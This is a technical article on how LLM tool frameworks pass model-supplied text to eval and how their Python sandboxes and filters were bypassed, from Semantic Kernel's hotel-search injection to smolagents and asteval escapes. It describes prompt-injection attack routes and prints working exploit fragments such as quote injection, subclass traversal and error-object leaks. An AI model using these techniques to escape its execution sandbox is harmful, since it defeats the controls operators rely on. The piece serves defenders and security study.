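Search tools can also pass their arguments to eval, although the need for it is less obvious than in a calculator. Microsoft (2026) built a hotel finder to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python version of its Semantic Kernel framework. The hotels were in an in-memory vector store, which keeps records in the application's memory, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Semantic Kernel compares embeddings to find the records closest to a request.

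A search for hotels in Paris goes through these steps:

1. The model calls the function `search_hotels` with the argument `city="Paris"`.
2. Semantic Kernel writes a filter as text. The filter is a lambda, a small unnamed Python function, and reads `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`.
3. `eval` turns the text into a working function.
4. Semantic Kernel applies the function to the hotels and keeps those in Paris.
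5. It ranks the remaining hotels by how closely their embeddings match the request.

Microsoft (2025) described lambda filters as "clean, readable, and type-safe" when it introduced them for developers. A lambda that a developer writes in the source code contains no outside text. The vulnerability arose because Semantic Kernel also generated lambdas itself and inserted whatever the model had supplied as the city.

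A quotation mark in the city name is enough to change the filter:

```python
city = "Paris"
print(f"lambda x: x.city == '{city}'")
# lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'

city = "Paris' or x.city == 'Rome"
print(f"lambda x: x.city == '{city}'")
# lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or x.city == 'Rome'
```

The second city name closes the quoted string early, adds another comparison and leaves a new string open for the template to close. The search then returns hotels in both cities. An attacker can replace the second comparison with other Python code, which runs in step 4, when Semantic Kernel applies the filter to a hotel.

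The same mistake would affect honest users. With this template, a search for the Italian city of L'Aquila would cause a syntax error, because the apostrophe closes the quoted string after the L. A developer who saw that error might easily mistake it for a minor formatting bug.

An attacker can exploit the flaw only if they can influence the agent's input through prompt injection and the agent has the search plugin backed by the in-memory store in its default configuration. The in-memory store requirement probably excludes many large applications, because such a store loses its records when the program stops. In its March advisory, Microsoft (2026) recommends avoiding the store in production as a workaround. The advisory also describes an attack that needs no model and targets applications that let users submit filter strings over the network.

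### Three checks and how the attack passed them

Semantic Kernel's developers had expected someone to try this. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel parsed it into an AST and made two checks, and it then ran the filter with a further restriction:

- The text had to be a lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions.
- The text could not contain names on a blocklist, such as `eval`, `exec`, `open` and `__import__`.
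- `eval` ran the text with an empty set of builtins.

Microsoft gives four reasons why these measures failed. The first is that the blocklist was incomplete. The attack used four names missing from it. One was `__name__`, which holds a class's name and can be used to pick one class out of a long list. The others were the class that imports built-in modules, its loading method and the `os` function that runs commands. Microsoft has since also blocked `__class__` and `__subclasses__`, so the original list probably lacked those as well.

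Requiring a lambda did not help either, because a lambda can call functions and the attacker's code sat inside a valid one.

Removing the builtins failed for the same reason as in LoLLMs. The attack started from an empty tuple, which Python can create without builtins, and reached the importer through the class hierarchy.

Microsoft's fourth reason is a gap that the attack did not need. The blocklist applied to plain names and to attributes written with a dot, but Python parses square brackets as a different kind of node:

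```python
import ast
type(ast.parse("x.city").body[0].value)      # ast.Attribute
type(ast.parse("x['city']").body[0].value)   # ast.Subscript
```

An attacker could therefore have written a forbidden name in brackets. This has limited use because brackets don't read attributes from most Python objects. They do work on dictionaries, though, and Python stores a module's contents in a dictionary.

Microsoft demonstrated the attack with a locally run model. This shows that a prompt can lead to command execution, but not how often a leading commercial model would pass such a strange city name to the tool.

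### The four-layer fix

According to Microsoft, upgrading to version 1.39.4 of the Python package is enough, and the fix has four layers:

- An allowlist of AST node types permits comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literals and similar safe constructs.
- A second allowlist limits which functions a filter can call.
- A blocklist of attributes stops a filter from moving through the class hierarchy.
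- The only bare name a filter can use is the lambda's own parameter, such as `x`. References to `os`, `eval` or `type` cause an error.

The two allowlists and the rule on names are stronger than the old blocklist because they also exclude things the developers did not anticipate. This approach suits a search filter, which needs only a small part of Python.

The four layers would still accept the filter for Paris and Rome, because it contains only comparisons, the word `or`, text and the parameter `x`, all of which a legitimate filter might use. The layers prevent a city name from running commands, but a user could still widen a search. That would matter if, for example, an application used the filter to separate one customer's records from another's.

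Microsoft dealt with this in a further change, which was in the source code by April 2026. Semantic Kernel now passes each value through Python's `repr` function, which writes text as a properly quoted literal:

```python
city = "Paris' or x.city == 'Rome"
print(f"lambda x: x.city == {repr(city)}")
# lambda x: x.city == "Paris' or x.city == 'Rome"
```

Python has switched to double quotation marks, so the whole string is one odd city name again and matches no hotel. L'Aquila also works.

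The sources are less clear about which release contains which protection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) describes the 1.39.4 patch as blocking dangerous attribute names, and Miggo's analysis of the code change also mentions only a new blocklist. Other protections may have been added separately. NewReleases lists a change in 1.39.2 that "inversed" the in-memory filter's logic, and a commit list from Morph (2026) shows that the filter was refined on March 12, 2026, a day before the version number changed to 1.41.0. Version 1.39.4 fixes the reported flaw, but 1.41.0 or later is a better choice for anyone who wants all of these changes.

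Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the release of 1.39.4 to February 10, 2026. The CVE became public nine days later, and MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists a score of 10. Microsoft scored it 9.9 from the same component ratings and considered exploitation unlikely. It advises anyone who ran a vulnerable version to check for earlier attacks, for instance by looking for command shells that the agent's process started. Microsoft published these details together with those of CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in how Semantic Kernel transfers files to and from a sandbox.

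Spring AI, a Java framework for LLM applications, had a similar flaw. Its `SimpleVectorStore` evaluated filters in Spring's own expression language, SpEL. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) explains that an attacker who supplied the filter's key (`city` in the hotel example) could run code. Versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 fix this. A month later, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) disclosed that other parts of Spring AI failed to escape keys and values when translating filters for various databases. Input could therefore alter a query, much as the quotation mark adds Rome to the search. Versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 fix this second flaw.

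### Stored values and model replies

Text can also reach `eval` from a database. LangChain's `VectorSQLDatabaseChain` answers questions by querying one. NVD's *CVE-2024-21513 Detail* confirms that the chain tried to call `eval` on every value it retrieved, probably to turn stored text back into numbers and lists. A function with that behaviour might look like this:

```python
def read(value):
    try:
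        return eval(value)
    except Exception:
        return value

read("tea")          # gives 'tea'
read("[3, 4]")       # gives a list of two numbers
read("len('tea')")   # gives 3
```

`eval` raises an error on the word "tea", and `read` returns the word unchanged, so a developer who tests `read` with ordinary data will see nothing wrong. The third value is also text in a database, but `read` runs it as code.

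According to NVD, an attacker must control the input prompt, and the server must use this chain. The attacker could, for example, use a query that returns fixed text, as JFrog did against Vanna, and the chain would then evaluate that text.

An attacker who can save text in the database may not need to control the prompt, because another user's ordinary question could retrieve the text and `eval` would run it. The model would only have to write a normal query, so its resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent the attack. NVD doesn't describe this variant, but it follows from evaluating every value.

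The flaw affects `langchain_experimental` from 0.0.15 up to, but not including, 0.0.21. The package had reached 0.0.51 by February 2024, so the fix was at least five months old when NVD published the flaw on July 15.

NVD's *CVE-2024-4343 Detail* describes how PrivateGPT, an application for asking questions about private documents, called `eval` on a string from a model hosted on Amazon's SageMaker service to turn it into a dictionary. Versions up to 0.3.0 are affected. A parser for the string's data format would have produced the dictionary without running any code.

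### Harder to notice than a code tool

PALChain and the dataframe agents have to run Python to work. Their descriptions make this clear to developers, and LangChain now requires the `allow_dangerous_code` setting. But a developer who adds a hotel search sees a function with an argument called `city`. The `eval` is inside the framework, so searching the application's own code won't find it, and the developer has no obvious reason to sandbox the hotel search. In both cases, a successful attack runs the attacker's code in the host process.

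Describing the argument to the model as text doesn't protect the search, since "Paris' or x.city == 'Rome" is also text. A developer can protect an unpatched search by accepting only cities from a known list. This check has to run in ordinary code after the model fills in the argument, because a prompt instruction to use real city names would leave the decision to the model.

These features are easier to repair than PALChain because they need so little of Python. A calculator can use a parser for arithmetic, and a simple search filter can do without `eval` altogether:

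```python
def city_filter(city):
    return lambda x: x.city == city
```

This function builds the same filter that Semantic Kernel built for Paris, but Python compares the city as a value instead of evaluating it as code, so a quotation mark in the name has no special effect.

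## Why filters for Python code keep failing

A city search can work without `eval`, but a tool that runs whole scripts has to execute code somehow. Many developers have tried to make this safe with an in-process filter. Researchers bypassed the filters in PALChain, PandasAI and `PandasQueryEngine`. Many of these bypasses work because a Python program can start from almost any value and follow links to nearly everything else in the same process.

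### From an empty tuple to every loaded class

The dunder attribute bypass of PALChain could start from any value because every value links to its class, and every class links to its parent classes, up to the root class, `object`. A program can then list the subclasses of `object`. According to *Special Attributes*, a copy of a page from Python's documentation, this list contains only immediate subclasses, so the program has to repeat the step on each one to reach the rest.

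This fragment follows the links from an empty tuple, written `()`, with the builtins removed, and only counts the classes at the end:

```python
count = "().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__().__len__()"
eval(count, {"__builtins__": {}})   # gives a number in the hundreds
import statistics
eval(count, {"__builtins__": {}})   # gives a larger number
```

As in the attack on LoLLMs, Python never has to look up a name. The count rises after the import because the `statistics` module and the modules it imports define more classes.

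The builtins are a dictionary that connects names such as `open` to objects. Emptying it removes the names, but the objects stay in memory because the rest of the application needs them. In *PEP 578*, a proposal to add monitoring to Python, Dower (2018) explains the basic difficulty, which is that a sandbox has to deny untrusted code some functions that Python itself still needs. For instance, Python has to compile text into code whenever it imports a module from source.

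*Eval really is dangerous* (Batchelder, 2012) demonstrated attacks that used the list of classes. One found the class that Python uses for functions, built a function from meaningless instructions and crashed the interpreter. Another found the class behind the `quit` command and closed the interpreter cleanly. A third recovered the original builtins through a module that one of the classes used.

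In May 2003 a user of a Python mailing list asked whether an empty set of builtins would make `eval` secure. In *Python 2.3b1*, v. Löwis (2003) replied with a sketch of code that went from a number to the root class and then to the class for files. The sketch didn't run as written, but it contained the idea behind the PALChain bypass of 2024.

Python has `__subclasses__` for reasons unrelated to security. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, explained in the commit message that Python would use the list of subclasses to run faster. When a programmer adds a special method to a class, Python has to find and update that class's subclasses.

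### A problem of reachability

A generated program starts with a few objects: the values it can write directly, such as `()`, and whatever the framework supplies, such as `df`. It can then read an attribute, pick an item out of a collection or call a function, provided that the filter permits the operation. Each result is another object to which it can apply further operations. In symbols:

```
R₀   = S
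Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ { results of permitted operations on objects in Rₙ }
safe ⇔ no Rₙ contains an object in D
```

S is the set of starting objects, and Rₙ is everything the program can reach in n rounds of operations. D is the set of dangerous objects, such as a function that starts another program. It must also include functions like `read_pickle`, which can do harm in a single permitted call. An attacker needs only one path from S to D, so the developer of a filter must cut them all.

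Batchelder later wrote a program to search for such paths. *Looking for Python 3 builtins* (Batchelder, 2013) explains that the old path was unreliable in Python 3 because the class that had led to the builtins in Python 2 no longer seemed to be present at startup. A reader soon supplied a short new path, from a class to one of its methods, then to that method's global variables, which include the builtins. The program had missed this path because it examined objects made from classes but not the classes themselves, and followed attributes but not dictionary entries (Batchelder, 2013, *Finding Python 3 builtins*). The developer of a blocklist has a harder task, because they have to find every path.

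A blocklist cuts links by name, and the number of links keeps growing. Every imported library adds classes, functions and references to other modules. A new version of Python can add links too. Since version 3.10, for example, an `AttributeError` has carried a reference to the object that caused it:

```python
try:
    "tea".colour
except AttributeError as error:
    print(error.obj)   # prints tea
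```

A Python `AttributeError` can carry the object whose attribute was missing. This helps Python suggest the correct spelling of a mistyped attribute, but it also lets a program obtain an object through an error. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, report that JFrog exploited this behavior to bypass a filter on Python code in n8n, a workflow automation tool (CVE-2026-0863).

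Cohen and Fogel studied n8n's separate filter for JavaScript expressions. It parsed each expression into an AST and replaced dangerous names with lookups in a safe table. To decide how to replace a name, it checked the type of the AST node around it. The filter handled 25 node types and left the name unchanged for any other type. The JavaScript specification that Cohen and Fogel used defines 72.

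In January 2026, n8n released nine further security fixes. A month later, Cohen and Fogel bypassed all nine with one expression. The expression used JavaScript's spread syntax, which copies the contents of one object into another, and the filter had no rule for that syntax. The nine fixes took effect only when the expression ran, after the dangerous name had passed through the rewriting stage.

Cohen and Fogel conclude that nobody can fix this kind of filter. Their evidence is strong for blocklists, but the figure of 47 unhandled types makes n8n's filter look worse than they showed it to be. They confirmed that one of these types was exploitable and classified the others only by inspecting the syntax. The filter also allowed unfamiliar syntax by default, which contributed to the flaw. If it had rejected such syntax, the spread expression would only have caused an error and inconvenienced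 some users.

### Six causes of the published bypasses

The flaws in Python tools can be sorted by what the filter failed to cover. Some appear twice because the attack combined several gaps.

| Cause | What happens | Published cases |
|---|---|---|
| A missing name | The blocklist omits a dangerous function or attribute | CVE-2023-44467 and CVE-2024-27444 (PALChain); CVE-2023-39660 and CVE-2023-39661 (PandasAI); CVE-2024-6982 (LoLLMs); CVE-2026-26030 (Semantic Kernel) |
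| An alternative syntax | The filter checks one way of writing an operation but not another | CVE-2023-44467 (`__import__` instead of an import statement); square brackets in Semantic Kernel, which the published attack did not need |
| A name assembled at run time | The name is a string or encoded text when the filter inspects the code | CVE-2024-3271 (`safe_eval`); CVE-2024-12366 (PandasAI) |
| A permitted library function that runs code | The filter approves the call, and the function does the harm | HiddenLayer's `read_pickle` finding (`safe_eval`, no CVE); CVE-2026-25481 (Langroid) |
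| A library that re-exports a system module | A trusted library exposes a dangerous module that it imported for its own use | CVE-2024-12366 (PandasAI); CVE-2025-46724 (Langroid, before it had a filter) |
| A bug in the checker | The rule is right but the code that enforces it is wrong | CVE-2026-25481 (Langroid) |

NVIDIA's attack on PandasAI also had a step that fits none of these rows, in which the generated script edited the filter's list of permitted attributes. The script could reach the filter itself, which is a risk for any filter that keeps its rules in the same process as the code it restricts.

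Names assembled at run time are especially awkward for a filter that reads an AST. Python's text formatting can read an attribute whose name appears only inside a string:

```python
"{0.real}".format(3)   # gives '3'
```

The text in braces makes Python read the attribute `real` of the number 3. The AST contains a string and a call to `format`, but no attribute node for `real`. On its own, `format` returns only text, so it can leak a secret without giving the program the object. The sandbox in Jinja2, a Python library for text templates, is meant to control calls to `format`. According to Cohen and Fogel, one bypass reached `format` indirectly (CVE-2024-56326), and after that was patched, a second reached it through another template feature (CVE-2025-27516).

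In 2012, Batchelder guessed that `eval` might be safe if a filter rejected any text containing double underscores. A reader responded with code that joined single underscores into double ones at runtime. Another reader pointed out that this code called `eval` from within `eval`, which would fail if the builtins were removed. Filtering double underscores and removing the builtins can therefore each block attacks that the other misses. LlamaIndex combined both measures in `safe_eval` but left `getattr` available.

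The six causes need different repairs. A developer can add a missing name in minutes, but another may turn up soon. PALChain's second bypass became public less than five months after the first. Developers can fix a bug in the checker permanently. Permitted functions that run code are the hardest to address, because users may need them.

### What a check can and cannot establish

A better filter might try to work out what a program will do before running it. No filter can do this correctly for every program. Suppose that somebody has written a function `prints_hello`, which takes any program and always determines correctly whether it will print "hello". Another programmer can then write this:

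```python
def contrary():
    if not prints_hello(contrary):
        print("hello")
```

If `prints_hello` returns `True`, `contrary` prints nothing. If it returns `False`, `contrary` prints "hello". Either answer is wrong, so no such function can always be right. The same argument works if `contrary` does something harmful instead of printing. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about a program's behaviour, except those that have the same answer for all programs.

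The theorem rules out a check that is right about every program. It leaves room for a check that is sound, meaning that every program it accepts is harmless, as long as the check may also reject harmless programs. A very small example accepts only digits, spaces and two signs:

```python
import re

def accept(text):
    return bool(re.fullmatch(r"[0-9+\- ]+", text))

accept("2 + 3")        # True
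accept("len('tea')")   # False, although it is harmless
```

Text that passes this check can't name a function or read an attribute, so it can't reach a dangerous object. The check still needs a length limit, because a very long input could exhaust the interpreter. If the check also allowed powers, even a short input could do so. One of Batchelder's readers gave the example `9**9**9**9**9`, which would use up all the memory. A claim that a filter is sound therefore has to specify which harms it covers.

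A filter is much harder to make sound once it allows attribute access. The effect of `x.run` depends on which object `x` holds when that line runs, and the source text often doesn't determine this. Either the filter has to reject nearly all attributes, or something has to check each access at runtime.

Two systems combine both kinds of check. *STELP* (2026) allows only listed parts of Python's grammar and a short list of builtins, and blocks certain dunder methods. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about medicines and rejects any generated program containing a `while` loop, a `with` block, a class, a lambda or one of several other constructs. The remaining programs could still traverse Python's object model, so the assistant exposes its search functions to them only through a proxy that blocks access to dunder attributes.

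If a program fails a check, the assistant sends the original question to an ordinary search function instead, so the checks can be strict even if they reject some good programs. A tool that draws custom charts usually has no such fallback, so its developers face pressure to relax the rules whenever a legitimate script fails a check.

### rexec and Bastion

Python's developers tried to restrict untrusted code long before language models wrote any. Python once included a system for this, which the documentation page *Restricted Execution* compares to a padded cell. A trusted program set up the restricted environment and decided what the untrusted code could use. For instance, it could replace the builtin `open` with a version that could read files but not write them, and the untrusted code would call this version by the usual name. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the system to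 run small programs from web pages.

Python restricted any code whose builtins dictionary was not the standard one. It blocked access to certain attributes, including the one that links a function to its global variables. Programmers used these restrictions through two modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`.

Python 2.2 merged built-in types with user-defined classes, which created new ways to inspect objects. Restricted mode blocked too few of these, which caused most of the vulnerabilities in `rexec`, according to van Rossum (2003) in *new features for 2.3?*. Earlier versions had security problems too, but in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, van Rossum (2003) described the new holes as "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". He announced on January 6, 2003, that the next releases would disable `rexec` and `Bastion` because nobody had the resources to repair them. Python 3 removed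 `rexec` altogether (Python, *rexec*).

In February 2009 a developer known as Tav proposed reviving restricted mode with a six-line patch. Tav believed that only a few more attributes, including `__subclasses__`, needed blocking. In the discussion that van Rossum (2009) opened, the developer Benjamin Peterson objected that future changes to the language would surely introduce new ways around the restrictions. Tav also wrote a sandbox called safelite.py and challenged Python's developers to break it, which they soon did.

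### pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a Python developer, thought Tav's idea was worth pursuing and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes how the sandbox used an allowlist for builtins and a blocklist for object attributes. A chatbot on a French Python channel ran users' code in pysandbox, and most of those users were trying to break out of it.

Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, describes how the sandbox was repeatedly bypassed. Three months after the release, somebody found that untrusted code could modify the builtins dictionary and so interfere with the sandbox's own functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of deleting items from a dictionary, then had to block another way of changing the same dictionary. More vulnerabilities followed seven months later.

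In a 2013 security contest, attackers found two more escapes in less than a day. In the first, the attacker used the builtin `compile` to treat an arbitrary file as Python code. When Python found a syntax error, it displayed the faulty line, so the attacker could read the file one line at a time without calling `open`. In the second, the attacker used an error to obtain a traceback, Python's record of the function calls in progress. The attacker could then follow the traceback to the trusted part of the program and read its global variables.

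Stinner fixed both flaws but regarded the first as proof that a sandbox inside Python could not work. Pysandbox had blocked `open`, yet an apparently unrelated function also gave access to files. To be confident in pysandbox, someone would have to review the whole core of Python, and two of the core's directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Stinner made the same point to another would-be sandbox developer in 2016, saying that merely giving untrusted code access to strings exposed about 20,000 lines of C (quoted in D'Aprano, 2016, *Challenge*).

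The protections had also made pysandbox impractical. They blocked even the ordinary statement for deleting a dictionary item, and Stinner thought pysandbox unusable for anything more complex than a short sum. Stinner had originally hoped to make it part of Python, according to a follow-up message, but now advised developers to run the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, agreed that only platform-level protections deserved even slight trust. Coghlan added that Lua, a much smaller language, was also hard to secure from inside its own process.

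### Audit hooks

Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which Dower had proposed in PEP 578. A hook is a function that Python calls when a program does something notable, such as opening a file or importing a module. The hook can record the event or stop it by raising an error. Audit hooks resemble a sandbox, and they have an advantage over an AST filter because they respond to what a program does, regardless of how it is written.

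Dower nevertheless presented hooks mainly as a tool for detection. According to the proposal, every past attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard version of Python, had failed, and there was no feasible general way to determine whether an operation was safe. Some people still built sandboxes from hooks, including for a security contest in 2021. Contestants reported their escapes to Python's security team as flaws in the language. Stinner, writing as vstinner (2021), replied that PEP 578's design explicitly excluded this use.

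Python's developers later warned in the documentation that malicious code can easily disable or bypass audit hooks added from Python (*Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*). Hooks added in C before Python starts are harder to remove, but anyone relying on them must also take out modules that can change arbitrary memory.

### Whether a filter still raises the cost of an attack

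An incomplete filter can still be useful. PandasAI's first sandbox probably stopped one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tried. Filters can also catch mistakes, such as a model-written script that deletes a directory nobody asked the model to delete.

Van Rossum defended imperfect barriers on similar grounds. In 2009 he favoured adding some of Tav's restrictions because Tav planned to use them on App Engine, Google's service for hosting applications. App Engine had its own sandbox around each application, which nobody had broken in the nine months since its release. If Tav's filter failed, that outer sandbox would limit the damage. A participant in a 2010 discussion of pysandbox, quoted in Stinner's *Challenge* (2010), similarly suggested that Google's Python restrictions were mostly there to show users what they could do, while the operating system provided the real security.

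A filter is harder to justify when it is the only defense. Finding a bypass may take skill, but others can easily copy it once it is published. LLM frameworks are mostly open source, so an attacker can also install a copy and test the filter in private before sending a prompt to the real application.

Language models have also made it faster to find syntax that a filter misses. Cohen and Fogel had one generate test expressions for the syntax that n8n's filter did not handle, which led them to the spread expression. They estimate that testing all 47 node types this way would take hours, while manual analysis might have taken months.

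Dower also objects that blocking an attacker early tends to drive them to a method that is harder to detect. A filter that reports what it blocks would reduce this problem. A script for a bar chart has no obvious reason to use `__subclasses__`, so trying to use it is good evidence of an attack. An administrator who sees the report could suspend the user before a second attempt.

Filters remain popular partly because they are convenient. Liu and colleagues note that conventional sandboxes are large, which makes lightweight applications harder to deploy, and that strict limits may break a framework's functions. A filter comes with the library and needs no setup. But a developer who sees a function named `safe_eval` may wrongly conclude that no other protection is necessary.

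*MoMHa* (2026), a system in which a model writes programs that control how another model works, uses a filter as one of several layers of defense. The filter rejects programs that import any module on a long list or call functions such as `eval`, `open` and `getattr`. The rest run in a sandbox with time limits and without the application's environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys. The published list of banned attributes includes `system` and `popen` but not `__subclasses__`, so stopping a program that follows Python's object links depends on how well the sandbox confines it.

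## Restricted languages and interpreters that run only permitted operations

A developer can define a small language and implement only that, rather than start with all of Python and try to filter out the dangerous parts. An operation the developer never considered then causes an error instead of running. LangChain took a step in this direction when it began using numexpr in LLMMathChain, although numexpr still passed expressions to `eval`.

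### A language for arithmetic

Four rules are enough for arithmetic on whole numbers. The bar means "or", and braces mark a part that can occur any number of times, including none:

```
expression = term   { ("+" | "-") term }
term       = factor { ("*" | "/") factor }
factor     = number | "(" expression ")"
number     = digit { digit }
```

The free-seat calculation, `38 * 24 - 117`, fits these rules as two terms joined by a minus sign. `(2 + 3) * 4` also fits, but `len('tea')` does not, because no rule allows letters. Even `-3` is outside the language, because a minus sign must come between two terms.

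A short program can evaluate this language without calling `eval`:

```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def run(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) is int:
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        return OPS[type(node.op)](run(node.left), run(node.right))
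    raise ValueError("not in the language")

run(ast.parse("38 * 24 - 117", mode="eval").body)   # gives 795
run(ast.parse("len('tea')", mode="eval").body)      # raises ValueError
```

The language uses Python's parser, which also accepts a few number formats that aren't in the language's grammar, such as `1_000`. Every value is a number and every operation returns a number, so no sequence of operations can lead to a dangerous object. The language also doesn't support exponentiation, so a short input can't produce an enormous result.

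The pandas expression that found Tokyo, `df['city'][df['population'].idxmax()]`, needs names, strings, square brackets, attributes and function calls. Names and strings are easy to add. Attributes are harder, because a rule that let `run` look up `idxmax` on a real dataframe would also let it look up every other attribute the dataframe has. Safety would then depend on pandas instead of the grammar. The developer could permit only a few attribute names, as Langroid did, or write a separate version of `idxmax`. A chart script would need even more of Python.

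### Three ways to enforce the rules

The easiest approach to implement is to check a program's AST against a list of permitted node types and then run the program in ordinary Python. Semantic Kernel's repaired search filter does this, as does the data-analysis tool in QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution*, which also limits imports to numerical and statistical modules. A program that passes the check runs at full speed, but it works with real Python objects, and nothing checks what it accesses through them as it runs.

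A custom interpreter, like `run` above, walks the tree and carries out each operation itself. It can therefore check values as they arise, but it is slower, and its developers must reimplement every piece of syntax it supports.

A translator turns the program into a new one with the same logic and added safeguards, such as a counter in each loop.

### STELP: translation with limits

*STELP*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the American bank Capital One, describes a translator for generated code. It handles a program in these steps:

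1. STELP parses the program and compares its AST with a subset of Python that the developer has chosen.
2. It replaces each node with a call to its own function for that type of node. For `x = 1 + 3`, one function handles the assignment and another the addition.
3. It runs the result one statement at a time, keeps track of the variables, and enforces limits on time, loops and recursion.
4. Calls to outside tools go through a proxy service, with time limits and automatic retries.
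5. If STELP blocks the program, a language model explains why, and the model that wrote the code tries again.

In the Python version, steps 2 and 3 happen together, so STELP works much like a custom interpreter. Because it runs one statement at a time, a program may have done part of its work before STELP blocks it. In one of the researchers' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds a record to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the program there, but the record is presumably already in the database.

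To test the blocking, the researchers started with HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems with solutions. They had Llama 3.3 70B insert unsafe code into the solutions, and human annotators removed the poor results. This left 470 unsafe programs covering 12 kinds of weakness, from calls to `eval` to infinite loops. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the safe programs.

| What stopped the unsafe program | Programs |
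|---|---|
| A function that was not permitted | 311 |
| A `while True` loop | 70 |
| A missing key, a wrong type or division by zero | 24 |
| An import that was not permitted | 22 |
| The time limit | 19 |
| Limits on recursion or loop nesting, or a numeric overflow | 19 |
| Syntax that was not permitted | 5 |

The list of permitted functions accounted for about two thirds of the stopped programs, and the restriction on syntax accounted for very few. The 24 programs in the third row seem to have stopped because of ordinary errors, which Python would probably have raised as well.

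STELP's perfect score on this test is limited evidence of how it would perform in a real application, because the researchers chose its settings by finding the fewest permissions that would let the test's own safe programs run. Developers of a real application have to choose permissions before they know what users will ask for. A model also wrote the test's unsafe programs from descriptions of common weaknesses, whereas the people who broke PALChain and PandasAI studied a particular filter and looked for gaps in it.

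The comparison with CodeShield, Meta's tool for spotting insecure code, has a similar problem. CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones, but the researchers acknowledge that it covers only two of the 12 kinds of weakness.

The researchers tested correctness on 361 programs from a public dataset, and STELP produced the expected output for every one. They had selected programs compatible with STELP's settings, so the result shows that STELP runs its subset of Python faithfully but does not measure how much ordinary Python code falls within that subset.

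STELP usually adds little running time. Across 262 programs, each run 30 times, it took a median of 0.19 milliseconds longer than `exec`. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down far more, one by 520 milliseconds. Loops had the highest overhead of the statement types timed, probably because the checks repeat on every pass.

### Smolagents: a custom interpreter with real functions

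Smolagents is a Hugging Face library for building agents that act by writing Python. By default, it runs their code inside the application, in a custom interpreter named `LocalPythonExecutor`. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, this interpreter walks the AST one operation at a time and raises an error at any operation its developers have not defined. The code can import 11 standard modules, such as `math` and `datetime`, and any others that the application's developer authorises. A `while` loop stops after a million iterations.

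The developers had anticipated modules that expose other modules. `random` is on the list and holds a reference to `os`, and the executor raises an error if a program follows it. But the executor also supplied programs with some of Python's own functions, including `getattr`, and Miggo explains that it checked only the final result of each expression. The following line shows why that matters:

```python
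list(map(len, ["tea", "rice"]))   # gives [3, 4]
```

When code uses `map` to apply `len` to two items, Python's own `map` calls `len` twice outside the custom interpreter. The interpreter then checks the resulting list of numbers, which is harmless. If the code used `getattr` instead of `len`, those calls could fetch a forbidden module and use it before the interpreter checked anything.

That flaw is CVE-2025-5120. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, published on July 27, 2025, lists version 1.14.0 as affected and 1.17.0 as fixed. The patch wrapped the functions so that the executor checks what each call returns. Several people had found ways to escape the executor at about the same time, and huntr's list of vulnerability reports, *huggingface / smolagents*, includes two more such reports from that month, both marked as duplicates.

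In September, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-9959, with a severity score of 7.6. The executor checked dunder attributes incompletely, so a program could reach the list of loaded classes from an ordinary function. Version 1.21.0 blocks the published route, but JFrog still advises developers not to use the local executor.

The fix was incomplete. Eric-z (2026), in *HuggingFace smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 CWE-693*, explains that Hugging Face had put the new check in the function that handles ordinary attribute access. A statement such as `basket.total += 1` also reads an attribute and writes it back, but a different function handled it and had no check. The flaw became CVE-2026-4963 in March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* notes that the vendor did not respond, and Kodem's *CVE-2026-4963* lists no fixed version. A custom interpreter has separate code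 for each piece of syntax, so its developers have to apply each safety rule everywhere it is relevant.

Hugging Face's descriptions of the executor have also been inconsistent. *Secure code execution* called it "certainly not watertight" as early as version 1.13.0, but the 1.25.0 edition of *Python code executors* still described it as "suitable for running untrusted code". In the next edition, Hugging Face removed that phrase and wrote that the executor "is not a security sandbox".

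### Asteval: an error that carries an object

Asteval is a Python library that evaluates mathematical expressions and small programs by walking their AST. It restricts which attributes a program can read, but it formatted text by calling Python's own `format` method on a string that the program could influence, according to GCVE's *ASTEVAL Allows Maliciously Crafted Format Strings to Lead to Sandbox Escape* (2025).

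On its own, `format` could only have leaked text. OpenCVE's *ASTEVAL Vulnerable to Maliciously Crafted Format Strings Leading to Sandbox Escape* describes how an attacker could get the object as well, by causing an error on purpose:

```python
try:
    "{0.real.colour}".format(3)
except AttributeError as error:
    print(error.obj)   # prints 3
```

`format` reads `real` from the number 3 but fails to find `colour`, and the program takes the object from the resulting error, as in the attack on n8n. Asteval's rules block programs from reading protected attributes directly, but they did not apply inside `format`. The flaw, CVE-2025-24359, has a severity score of 8.4, and asteval 1.0.6 fixes it.

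GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* lists two more flaws from 2026, so version 1.0.6 is probably no longer enough. One lets a program raise an exception that asteval does not catch, which can shut down the whole application. The other is more serious and works in asteval's default configuration when NumPy is installed. NumPy arrays can share their memory with C code, and an expression could use this feature to read and write any memory in the process. The attack needed no import, no dunder attribute and no call to `eval`, `exec` or `getattr`, which Python filters usually look for.

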